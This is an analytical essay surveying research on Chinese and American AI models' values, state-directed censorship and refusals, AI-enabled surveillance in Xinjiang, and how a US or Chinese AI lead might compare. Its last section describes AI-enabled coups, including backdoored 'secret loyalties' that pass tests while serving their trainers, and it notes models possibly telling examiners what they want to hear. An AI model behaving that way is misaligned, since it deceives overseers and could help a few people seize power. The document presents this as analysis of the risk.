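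Each model answered each questionnaire 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. The researchers repeated this after telling the model that it was Chinese, and again after telling it that it was American. They compared the answers with those of 1,032 people for the moral questionnaire and 5,165 for the World Values Survey, roughly half Chinese and half American. Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so the researchers corrected for this before comparing answers. They then scored how similar each model's pattern of answers was to each person's, where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 means no relation.

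All twenty models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese. On the World Values questions, the average similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Five models refused to answer some of these questions, so the comparison leaves them out. On the moral questionnaire the gap was about 0.18, with no detectable difference between Chinese and American models. Asking in Chinese or telling the model it was Chinese narrowed the gap a little.

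On the moral questionnaire, the gap came from the statements about care, the wish to spare others physical and emotional harm. Americans and models rated these much higher than Chinese respondents did. On the other survey, the gap came mostly from four questions. The Americans and the models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits without being entitled to them.

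Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes, because the companies keep their training data secret. About half the text on the web is in English, and Chinese companies need as much text as they can get. Developers everywhere also train their models to be "harmless", which is close to what the care statements measure. Some Chinese companies may have trained their models on the output of American ones. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of this, and DeepSeek's model has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4.

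The study is good evidence that a model does not automatically absorb the attitudes of the people who live around its developer, but much weaker evidence about politics. The World Values Survey asks about political regimes, but it has no Chinese answers to those questions, so the researchers had to leave them out. On the moral statements closest to politics, which concern authority and loyalty, the models' answers leaned slightly towards those of the Chinese respondents. The moral questionnaire also separates Chinese and American respondents poorly. The average Chinese answer was slightly more similar to the answers of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese people.

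### What Chinese law asks of developers

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party's official list of twelve such values includes patriotism and harmony, but also democracy, freedom and equality, so an engineer could not tell from the list what a chatbot should say about Tibet. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the rules also require companies to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability.

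The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, gives developers more practical instructions. Before collecting training text from a website or dataset, a developer must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer may not use that source. The developer must then filter everything it collects, using keywords, automatic classifiers and human checks. Developers may use foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data.

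The standard also recommends ways to train the model. For example, developers can keep a bank of questions likely to provoke a forbidden answer, and use it to correct the model and to test it again after every update. They can also give the model extra training on examples that trained staff have labelled as safe or unsafe. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, but it must answer all others, so a company can't comply simply by having its chatbot decline to talk about politics.

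Many of the risks would worry a regulator in any country. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, notes that the technical document behind the standard covers algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright breaches. But it also contains guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. A related draft standard on training data, also translated by CSET, lists violations of the core socialist values first among its categories of risk. An earlier draft from the State Administration for Market Regulation, according to its translators, targeted pornography and hate speech as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

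The standard is formally only a recommendation, but regulators use it when a company registers a public chatbot, so companies have good reason to follow it. The website Tech Jacks Solutions describes a test with 1,000 questions for the 90% rule and another 300 that the model should refuse at least 95% of the time. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The translators doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

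### What the models refuse

If these rules work, Chinese models should treat politics in China differently from politics elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested this with requests that differed in only one respect at a time. They also wanted to know whether the models make the same distinction as human censors. In 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors left up much criticism of the government but removed posts that could bring people together to act. Criticism can be useful to a dictatorship because it shows the leaders where their officials are failing.

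The requests came from an imaginary citizen with an opinion on one of 18 policies, such as a pension reform or new rules for online speech. Half the requests were for help organising something peaceful and lawful, such as a petition, a boycott or a one-day strike, and the other half were for help with writing or research that the citizen could do alone. The citizen supported the government's policy in half of the requests and opposed it in the other half. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and invented towns, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

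The four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% in invented towns. Moonshot's model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined when the city was Chinese and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests for help with collective action more often than other requests, at 59.7% compared with 32.6%. This was true even for government supporters, who were refused 53.7% of the time when they wanted to organise and 23.6% when they were working alone. This is roughly what King and his colleagues would predict. But the models also refused 42% of requests from critics who were working alone, which goes beyond the human censors' rule. The models seemed able to tell the difference. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, the three models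 that completed the task labelled 95% of the solitary criticism correctly, as involving no mobilisation.

The American models also refused 22.9% of the requests about China, but none of those about foreign democracies. Chinese law can't easily explain that. The models may have been protecting the user, since organising a protest in China can get a person arrested. But protectiveness would have to be far stronger in Chinese models to account for the whole difference between them and the American ones. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know why any of the models behave as they do, and their experiment could not show it.

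When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often evaded the question without openly refusing, doing so in 23% of answers in Chinese compared with 2% in English. The gap was still smaller in Chinese when the researchers counted evasions as refusals.

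In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with plain facts. They asked 19 models to write social media posts making 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. They then asked for posts making 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. This table shows the share of requests that some of the models carried out.

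| Model | Developer's country | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | United States | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |

Z.ai, which makes GLM 5.2, is under the same law as DeepSeek and Moonshot, yet criticism of China affected its model less than it affected OpenAI's. Z.ai evidently has some choice in how it applies the rules, at least for customers who use an international service, as these researchers did. Kimi's result is partly due to a separate filter on Moonshot's servers, which blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts (each claim came in four wordings) before the model could answer. Anyone running the model without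 the filter would get a different result on those prompts.

### Answers that mislead

When a model refuses to answer, the user at least knows that something is missing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for misleading answers instead. They tested seven Chinese and two Western models that can interpret pictures, using photographs of subjects such as the Hong Kong protests and the camps in Xinjiang. Some models described the column of tanks in Beijing in 1989 as a military parade, or a detention camp as a vocational training centre.

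Across 21,708 answers, the Chinese models gave the official Chinese version of events 12.9% of the time and the Western models 4.0%. Most of the difference came from sensitive pictures, where the rates were 18.4% and 5.9%, compared with 3.5% and 0.4% for uncontroversial ones. The behaviour depended more on what a model had learned about a subject than on the picture it was given. The rate was 36.5% when the researchers named the subject without showing a picture, and 9.8% when they showed the same subjects as pictures.

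Nine models are too few to establish that the developer's nationality is responsible for the difference, which was not statistically significant after the usual corrections. Chinese models gave the official version about 3.2 times as often as Western ones according to one AI judge, but about 1.6 times as often according to a second AI judge and a panel of human experts. The human experts often disagreed with one another about which answers counted as the official version.

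Language had a clearer effect. Every model, including the Western ones, gave the official version more often when asked in Chinese. The overall rate rose from 5.9% to 16.0%.

Yang and colleagues also compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The share of answers giving the official version rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and finally 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. The newer models were somewhat larger, and the last one had a different design, so politics may not explain all of the change. But a developer that has to avoid forbidden content and still answer ordinary questions would want a model that gives the official version more often and refuses less.

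The evidence about Taiwan is more limited. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in English and in the traditional Chinese script that Taiwan uses. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, counted an answer as a pass only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and avoided Beijing's stock phrases, so a neutral description of the dispute could fail. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none of the questions in either language, while GPT-5.2 passed all of them in both. Among the models in between, country of origin did not reliably predict the score. The Chinese model MiniMax M2 and the American model Grok 3 each passed five questions in Chinese and six in English, and the French model Mistral Large 3 did worse than either.

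Ko emphasizes the results for DeepSeek Chat, which passed on five questions in Chinese but only one in English. He suggests that Chinese developers may be deliberately aiming propaganda at foreigners. The difference is barely statistically significant by his test, and it rests on four questions that the model passed only in Chinese. If each of the four had been equally likely to favor either language, all four would favor the same language one time in eight. The picture-reading models also showed the opposite pattern, giving Beijing's version more often in Chinese.

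### How a liberal model can also be a censored one

The surveys seem to show that Chinese models have rather American values, while the other experiments show that many of them follow the Party line. Both can be true, because developers can shape a model's values and its prohibitions at different stages. A model picks up general attitudes from its training text, and Chinese and American companies use much of the same text. The developer can add prohibitions later, by training the model further on a limited set of subjects or by putting a filter in front of it. A developer can therefore train a model not to help with a petition in Wuhan without changing its opinion of corporal punishment.

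That would explain why the unusual behaviour is concentrated on a few subjects, and why Moonshot can enforce some of it with a filter. But the division is not always clear. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), which Quelle and colleagues cite, found that models rate a government more favourably in its own national language if that government tightly controls the media. The likely reason is that the training data contains so much state media. This would also help explain why Western models gave Beijing's version more often in Chinese, even without a prohibition added by Beijing.

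The two sets of experiments also cover mostly different subjects. A survey without questions about one-party rule could not have detected loyalty to the Party. Chinese models may give liberal answers about sex and divorce only because no official has cared what a chatbot says about them. If the government started to care, it could add those subjects to the tests that models must pass. The trend in the Qwen models suggests that the answers could then change a lot within a few generations.

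If future AI acts on principles absorbed from shared data, it would matter less who built it. A superintelligence from Shanghai might have much the same morals as one from San Francisco, which the Party would be unlikely to see as a victory. The outcome under a Chinese lead would then be less bad than people fear.

### Whom the AI obeys

The leading American developers publish documents about how their models should behave, and these deal more directly than the Chinese standard does with whose orders a model should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024, ranks the instructions a model receives. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of a business that has built a product on the model, then the user's. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on the model's own judgement. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately,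 even if Anthropic makes the request, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

If a refusal like that held up under pressure, it would restore one of the checks that an obedient army removes. However, Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist when the company corrects it, retrains it or shuts it down. This is reasonable, since nobody can yet be sure that a model's values are sound. But it means the company could train the refusal out of the model, or a government with power over the company could force the company to. Both companies also write these documents themselves and can revise them.

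The Chinese standard mainly governs what a model may say. It applies to services that companies offer to the public, so it would not cover a system built for the police or the army. A model that refuses to help a citizen organise a strike might still help an official break one. None of the experiments compared a citizen's request with the same request from an official.

The nearest evidence comes from a test in which Liu and colleagues asked models to help with authoritarian projects, such as rigging elections, crushing the opposition and persecuting minorities. They compared the refusals with those for other harmful requests, such as hacking. Measured against that baseline, the Chinese models refused the authoritarian requests more often than the American models did, by 18.4 percentage points. With only eight models, a difference that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time,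 and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models. The test therefore gives no sign that Chinese models are more likely to help a would-be dictator.

In the main part of their study, Quelle and colleagues asked models to spread claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. Here too, the differences between models did not follow national lines. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek's spread the claims 62% to 67% of the time and Kimi K3 25%, though Kimi's low rate may be partly due to censorship. Among the American models, OpenAI's did so 45% to 54% of the time and Anthropic's 9% to 13%. Small models from the French company Mistral had the highest rate, about 90%.

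In both studies, the requests came from an anonymous member of the public. A government could demand its own copy of a model and have engineers remove any refusals it didn't want. A public chatbot's refusals today are therefore poor evidence of what a state could make a similar model do.

The surveys are even weaker evidence about a far more capable system. They record a model's single-number answers to short questions, and small changes in the question could alter its behaviour. Some of the models gave no answer on whether abortion was justifiable until the researchers described the model as Chinese or American. People who answer a questionnaire admirably do not always behave that way, and an AI that could run an army would face choices that no questionnaire describes. It might also work out which answers its examiners wanted.

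If developers align an AI to follow orders, its opinions hardly matter. The regime people fear would need an AI that did as it was told, whether or not it believed in socialism or anything else. A model could rate corporal punishment as never justifiable and still draw up a list of people to arrest if ordered to.

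## What Chinese surveillance shows about AI and repression

By 2018, police in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, were detaining people because a computer program had flagged them. This is the most direct evidence for the fourth claim, that advanced AI under Chinese control would mean a police state. It shows what the Communist Party has been willing to do with fairly crude AI. But the claim is about a Party with much better AI and no rivals left to fear, and it isn't obvious that such a government would behave the same way.

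### How Chinese police use AI

The police first need information about people. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, counts 700 million surveillance cameras in China, one for every two people, and more mobile phones than citizens. The police in the city of Jiujiang say they have more than 560 drones covering 4,200 square kilometres, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) report that the Human Rights Foundation paid for. China also has millions of informers and spies, who often work unpaid, according to the political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Weber quotes.

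This information is of limited use until someone combines it. Chinese cities and provinces bought their systems from different companies, and even within one city the police often can't connect their software to other services' software. The government has worked on this problem for the past fifteen years. Many cities now have a "city brain", a platform that combines data from cameras, traffic sensors and public services. The authorities have also linked systems across provincial borders, first around Beijing and then around Shanghai. Together, the two areas have about 283 million inhabitants, a fifth of China's population.

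Software then estimates how dangerous a suspect is. Since 2019, prosecutors and judges in Shanghai have used the "206 System", built by the company iFlyTek, to help decide whether to arrest suspects or give them suspended sentences. Two academics with inside access found that it uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors tell the defence only the result. Shanghai's prosecutors also use a newer model that recommends whether to prosecute. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the model recommends prosecuting must explain why and fill in an approval form. Few defendants can expect a court to correct a mistake, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

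The same data help commanders decide where to send officers. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, say they do this with a platform that includes DeepSeek's model and analyses suspects' movements and vehicles' features. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Yichang and Wuyishan as the first two cities to get it. People still set its goals and approve the crucial decisions. Weber describes a hypothetical scenario in which such a system punishes everyone who took part in a protest by barring them from public transport and telling their friends to avoid them.

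AI now does much of China's online censorship. It scans posts, flags possible violations and deletes banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller companies, which are legally required to police their own users. Most commercial models handle languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan badly, because supporting them brings in little money. The state is therefore paying for models in these languages, with the stated aim of monitoring what people write and say.

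Much of this evidence comes from police announcements and companies with products to sell, so it shows what the authorities want better than it shows how well the systems work. Ryan and colleagues judge that city brains are still at an early stage in using generative AI, but IPS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview with Ryan, describes a government that uses AI at scale to censor, control and monitor its people. Both descriptions can be right, because facial recognition is also AI and was widespread before chatbots existed.

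Many of these systems also have ordinary uses. Prosecutors in Anhui province use theirs on theft and dangerous driving cases, which they reportedly review in less than half the time. Courts in Brazil, which also face huge backlogs, have developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs. AI in a courtroom or a traffic camera is therefore weak evidence of a police state, much weaker than the surveillance in Xinjiang.

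### The platform in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathers data on the people of Xinjiang and flags those it rates as potential threats. Feldstein (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, describes it using Human Rights Watch's findings. It collected data from cameras, many with facial recognition, and from "wifi sniffers" that recorded the identifying addresses of phones and laptops. Checkpoints added number plates and identity cards, and the platform also drew on health, banking and legal records. Police were increasingly using handheld devices to copy contacts, messages and photographs from people's phones, and the government had begun a compulsory DNA database for residents aged 12 to 65. Feldstein did not know how much of the data from these last two sources went into the platform.

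Algorithms searched the data for patterns that might indicate a threat. Outsiders don't know how suspicious a pattern had to be before the platform flagged someone. Security forces could then detain that person indefinitely. At the time, Xinjiang had about 21 million people, and its camps held a million or more Muslims, mostly Uyghurs. Guards locked them in rooms and made them criticise themselves and recite promises to oppose separatism. It is unclear how many of them the platform had flagged.

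A system like this is bound to flag many harmless people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 1,000 of the 21 million residents was planning violence, and that the platform flagged 90% of those people and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 19,000 plotters and 210,000 innocent people, so about 92% of the people on the list would be innocent. Police who had to prove their cases in court would need to investigate every name, but police in Xinjiang could simply detain people. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions of the platform wrongly classified people as "high risk", and the police had orders to follow it without question. A government willing to detain innocent people can therefore use AI for repression long before the AI is accurate.

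The authorities used the platform alongside a very large police force. They built police stations every few hundred feet in some districts and staffed them with tens of thousands of security agents. Xinjiang's budget for security projects reportedly rose from $27 million in 2015 to more than $1 billion in the first quarter of 2017 alone. Feldstein argues that AI makes repression cheaper and lets a regime manage with far fewer people, and that a comparable system without AI would have cost much more. He may be right about the cost, but the government in Xinjiang still relied on a very large police force and used AI to make it more effective.

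### Whether the technology reduces protest

The government did so much else in Xinjiang that events there can't show how much the AI contributed. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested its effect by comparing prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, across China. They used news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched about three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with the police and other security agencies.

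The police bought more of this AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average), purchases in the next quarter were 0.20 standard deviations higher. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the variation in unrest predicted by local weather and by whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. A thunderstorm may keep protesters at home, but it has no other obvious effect on police software purchases. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

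It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. The police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues measured how much unrest rose in weather that favours protest, and found that it rose less where the police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras weakened it by more than half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, didn't either, which suggests that the result doesn't merely reflect modern or well-run local government.

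This second finding is less secure than the first. Two of the four versions of the main test for AI alone, including the basic one, are statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. Although the weather is random, the police did not choose at random where to buy AI, so other differences between prefectures could explain part of the effect. The effect is also modest. A government that had reduced weather-related unrest by a quarter would still face most of it, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

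They also followed the companies that won the contracts. A company's first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest led it to produce about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. One probable reason is that the police gave it access to surveillance video it could use to train its algorithms.

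Repression seems to have helped Chinese facial recognition companies keep up with those in freer countries, although Caplan expected a police state that shut out foreign influence to fall behind. Facial recognition is an unusually favourable case, because police cameras produce exactly the data it needs. The cameras are less useful to a company trying to build an AI scientist. The study also counted new products, most of which were small improvements.

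### Sales to other governments

Chinese companies also sell surveillance systems abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. In "smart city" systems, which cities often use for surveillance, China ranked first with 158 deals and Germany second with 124.

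Democracies sell a lot of surveillance technology, sometimes to undemocratic governments. American companies have announced deals with Kuwait, and the German company Bosch supplied security systems for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau. But compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American exports showed no such pattern. In 2018, according to Feldstein, the Chinese company CloudWalk reportedly agreed to supply facial recognition to Zimbabwe's security services. CloudWalk had also supplied the police in Xinjiang.

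Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest. Elections in these countries tended to become less free and fair at about the same time, although the unrest could have caused both the purchases and the decline. The data include only deals that became public, and American companies may be less willing to disclose theirs, but leaving the United States out of the comparison gave very similar results.

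These sales show that Chinese companies will help foreign rulers stay in control. They are weaker evidence that Beijing wants to impose its system on other countries, since the buyers wanted the technology and paid for it. Foreign buyers also get only the technology, without the millions of people the Chinese system still depends on.

### The people the system still needs

Pei believes that informants have done more than cameras or AI to help the Party suppress dissent. An informant can report a conversation in a kitchen, or notice that a neighbour has started to behave oddly. Advanced AI could take over some of this work. East Germany's secret police collected more information than their analysts could process, and AI could process that much. But AI would still need a microphone to overhear the kitchen conversation, so it could replace informants only where people kept a phone or another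 device close by.

Censors look easier to replace, and Ryan and colleagues expect the need for human reviewers to shrink. But after reviewing more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers, they concluded that companies still need people for their cultural and political judgement. A filter for forbidden words would miss the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in 2022, for example, though language models may well learn to recognise such gestures.

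Replacing the officers who knock on doors would matter more, since armed men can turn on the ruler they serve. The Party protects itself partly by keeping several rival security agencies, which takes a lot of people. Obedient robots could remove both the danger and the expense, but China is far from having them. In March 2025, the police in a district of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin. Police robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour and give people directions, but not to arrest anyone. The police maxim is "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Beraja and colleagues found a smaller change in Chinese prefectures. A year after buying facial-recognition AI, the police hired fewer new officers and gave a larger share of them desk jobs, where they can still refuse orders.

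The Party also depends on reports from local officials, who often play down riots and exaggerate successes. Weber observes that direct camera feeds would give Beijing a clearer picture because they bypass officials seeking promotion. But someone still has to decide where the cameras point and what counts as a disturbance, and until AI does that too, local officials will have ways to hide problems. Direct feeds would also make it harder for Beijing to claim it didn't know about local problems. The Party has long tolerated complaints about local officials because they deflect anger from the central government, but people will expect that government to fix problems if it can see them all.

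Better surveillance would not have prevented the two recent failures that Weber describes. In November 2022 thousands of people in several cities protested against Covid lockdowns after a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The unpopular policy came from Xi himself. In 2024 tens of thousands of students began cycling at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, 65 kilometres away. Officials watched for weeks with cameras and drones but misjudged what was going on, then abruptly stopped the rides when bicycles clogged the highway.

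Weber concludes from this that no amount of AI can protect the Party from its own mistakes and from people's unpredictability, which is too strong. An AI that understood people well might have warned Xi how much they hated the lockdowns, though a ruler who dislikes bad news might train it to stop giving any. A government with robot police could also survive mistakes that would bring down a government whose police might refuse to act. Weber himself mentions research showing that regimes that use digital repression last longer than those that don't.

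### From today's China to a permanent regime

People who expect the worst argue that the tools and the intention are already visible. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), an article on ASPI's site about its report, says that the Party is already using generative AI to deepen its repression. Official policy treats AI safety as part of national security, which includes the regime's security. In Xinjiang, the Party locked up a large part of a population with little regard for whether each person was guilty.

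The opposing argument is that the fear of a permanent police state assumes China will stay as it is in the 2020s. A prediction in 1970 that Maoism would last forever would have been wrong within ten years. Since 1949 the Party has forced farmers into collectives and then broken the collectives up. It abolished private business and later let entrepreneurs join the Party. It limited most couples to one child, and now allows three. It gave presidents a two-term limit in 1982 and removed it in 2018. It abandoned its Covid lockdowns weeks after the protests of 2022.

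These reversals are less reassuring than they look. The biggest came after Mao died, and others followed economic failure or public anger, all pressures that a ruler with advanced AI might escape. The Party has also tightened and loosened its rule over time without ever giving up its monopoly on power. So although its history is a good reason to doubt any forecast of what it will believe in 2100, there is little in that history to suggest it will let anyone else govern.

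*AI-tocracy* found that police purchases jumped in the quarter after unrest, and that the effect then faded. This fits Alexander's suggestion that a ruler with no revolt to fear would have less reason for repression. But the study measured only purchases, and police who stop buying cameras may leave up the ones they have.

The Party could keep changing course only if its AI obeyed whoever held office rather than one ruler's recorded wishes. On present evidence, the fourth claim is probably true of the first years of a Chinese lead, when the Party would still have enemies to fear, but it is much less certain to hold for the centuries after that.

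The pessimists' case would be stronger if Beijing extended Xinjiang's methods to provinces with little unrest, let software order detentions without a person's approval, or banned more acts as enforcement became cheaper. The optimists' case would be stronger if Beijing removed checkpoints and databases in Xinjiang after years of calm, or if courts regularly overruled the software. It would be even better evidence for the optimists if a new leader took office peacefully and undid his predecessor's controls, because that would show that the system could still correct itself.

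Arrests would fall if the Party relaxed its rules, but also if everyone became too frightened to break them. Feldstein notes that people who know algorithms are reading their messages have a strong reason to conform. To tell whether a fall in arrests reflected looser rules or greater fear, one would need to know what happened to people who organised a protest anyway.

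## Whether a future controlled from Beijing would be worse than one controlled from Washington

If China gained a decisive lead and its AI obeyed, the result would probably be a police state, at least at first. The fifth claim is that this would be much worse than the result of an American lead, so the claim depends as much on what Washington would do with a lead as on what Beijing would do.

No government or company gets to choose between the two futures. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online debate started by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, one participant points out that most real decisions only change how far China is behind, for example from 6–12 months to 3–6 months. The comparison between the two futures still matters because it determines how important those months are if the lead turns out to be decisive.

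### What a comfortable dictatorship would lose

Americans can vote their president out of office and attack him in print without going to prison, while Chinese citizens can't vote Xi Jinping out and put themselves in danger if they attack him in print. These rights are especially valuable when a government is about to acquire a power nobody has used before, because it is bound to make mistakes. Defenders of the United States also argue that courts, newspapers and private organisations would get in the way of anyone who tried to seize control with an early AGI. Elections would give Americans a few chances to change direction before anything became permanent, whereas the Chinese had to wait for Mao to die. If AI took most people's jobs, for example, Americans could elect a government that shared out the wealth.

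A person could expect most people to live quite well under permanent Chinese rule and still think it would be a disaster. Superintelligence might let the Party plan an economy that produces plenty for everyone, without another Great Leap Forward, the campaign that caused a famine and killed tens of millions of people. The Party might also allow more everyday freedom than it does now, once it no longer had to fear a revolt.

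On this view, the world would lose the chance of something much better. If the British government of 1750 had used a superintelligence to fix its values permanently, slavery would still be legal and women would still have no vote. Most of the people in charge would have seen nothing wrong with either. We presumably have blind spots too. Our treatment of farm animals may be one, and our descendants may treat conscious software just as badly if it turns out to be possible. To correct such mistakes, people must be free to argue for opinions that almost everyone else finds ridiculous, which is hard in a state that teaches Xi Jinping Thought as official doctrine. If humanity fills the galaxy, the gap between a tolerable civilisation and the best possible one could be vastly larger than the gap between a tolerable one and ours.

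This argument requires only that an open society be better at finding its mistakes, not that Westerners be wiser than anyone else. It can easily become flattery of the West, but Marxism is a Western idea too, and the United States has plenty of factory farms. Taiwan is a good reason to think that the system of government matters more than the culture. It shares much of its heritage with the mainland and was under martial law until 1987, but it is now a liberal democracy, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage.

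The argument also assumes that a victorious America would stay open. How much this matters can be illustrated with invented numbers. An open future, whose values keep improving, scores 100, a comfortable one that never changes scores 5, and loss of control scores 0. If a Chinese lead has a 5% chance of producing the open future and otherwise produces the comfortable one, its expected score is 9.75. If an American lead has a 30% chance of the open future and otherwise produces the comfortable one, its expected score is 33.5, so a Chinese victory is worth 29% as much as an American one. If the American chance is only 10% and the Chinese chance is still 5%, a Chinese victory is worth 67% as much.

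### Whether a ruler with nothing to fear would keep the camps

Alexander's doubt that anyone would build the camps without a revolt to fear is part of a broader argument in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He expects whoever controls a superintelligence to have so much wealth that sharing it costs almost nothing. Anyone who wanted a private paradise could have one, and there would be enough star systems for everybody. The ruler would only need to be "not actively a sadist" and to take the AI's good advice. Alexander thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet this standard. Some disputes would remain, such as how many children people may have. He would accept decisions on these made by the National People's Congress, under the US constitution or under Meta's corporate charter, and he doesn't think the choice among them is worth any risk to humanity's survival.

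The usual reply is that entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed. Stalin had beaten his main rivals by the end of the 1920s, but the worst of his terror came in 1937 and 1938. North Korea has had prison camps for most of its history. Alexander could answer that none of these rulers was really safe. Stalin feared war and traitors, and any North Korean leader has to worry about his own generals. No ruler has ever been as secure as the one Alexander imagines, so nobody can tell from history what such a ruler would do.

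A better objection is that governments also coerce people for reasons that have nothing to do with revolt. China limited most couples to one child, and officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations, because they believed that a smaller population would make the country richer. Xi has restricted young people's video games and disapproves of entertainment he considers decadent. A ruler like this could close the camps, dismiss the secret police and take no pleasure in anybody's suffering, and still make everyone live by his idea of a good life forever. Alexander's condition is therefore too weak. It should also require the ruler to let people live in ways that he thinks are wrong.

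Even the condition about sadism may exclude more people than Alexander expects. An online survey of just over 1,000 people in several countries asked whether they would create a system that made people who deserved it feel unbearable pain forever. Depending on the measure, 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents and 10% to 14% of Americans consistently endorsed ideas like this. Each country had few respondents, and people answer strange questions carelessly, so the difference between the countries may mean nothing. But if the figures are even roughly right, a substantial minority in both countries wants some people to be punished forever.

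Some people expect China to share wealth more fairly than the United States would. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that the Party keeps its capitalists under control, while American growth has mostly enriched people who were already rich. Xi has made "common prosperity" one of his slogans. Another participant replies that Xi also opposes "welfarism", and that in a downturn he would rather pay for factories than help people buy things. Both governments could change their policies if wealth became nearly unlimited. American voters could at least demand a fairer share, as long as their votes still counted.

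### How a few people could take over a democracy

A coup today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI would remove this obstacle, even in established democracies, and they describe three ways this could happen.

The simplest way for a president or a general to seize power would be to replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. He would present each step as a way to save money or keep up with China. By the time he gave an illegal order, few people would be left in a position to refuse it.

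The leaders of an AI company could instead build a secret loyalty into their systems, which would behave perfectly in tests and appear to serve the public while working for the people who trained them. A military robot might pass every security check and then join a coup. The loyalty could spread widely because, according to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. A human conspirator has to recruit each accomplice separately and risks exposure by any of them.

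The third way is to keep the best AI to oneself. A few officials or executives might have the only access to a system that designs weapons, plans campaigns, persuades people and hacks computers better than any human expert. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a handful of trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model. They could build up their power for months before the public knew the model existed.

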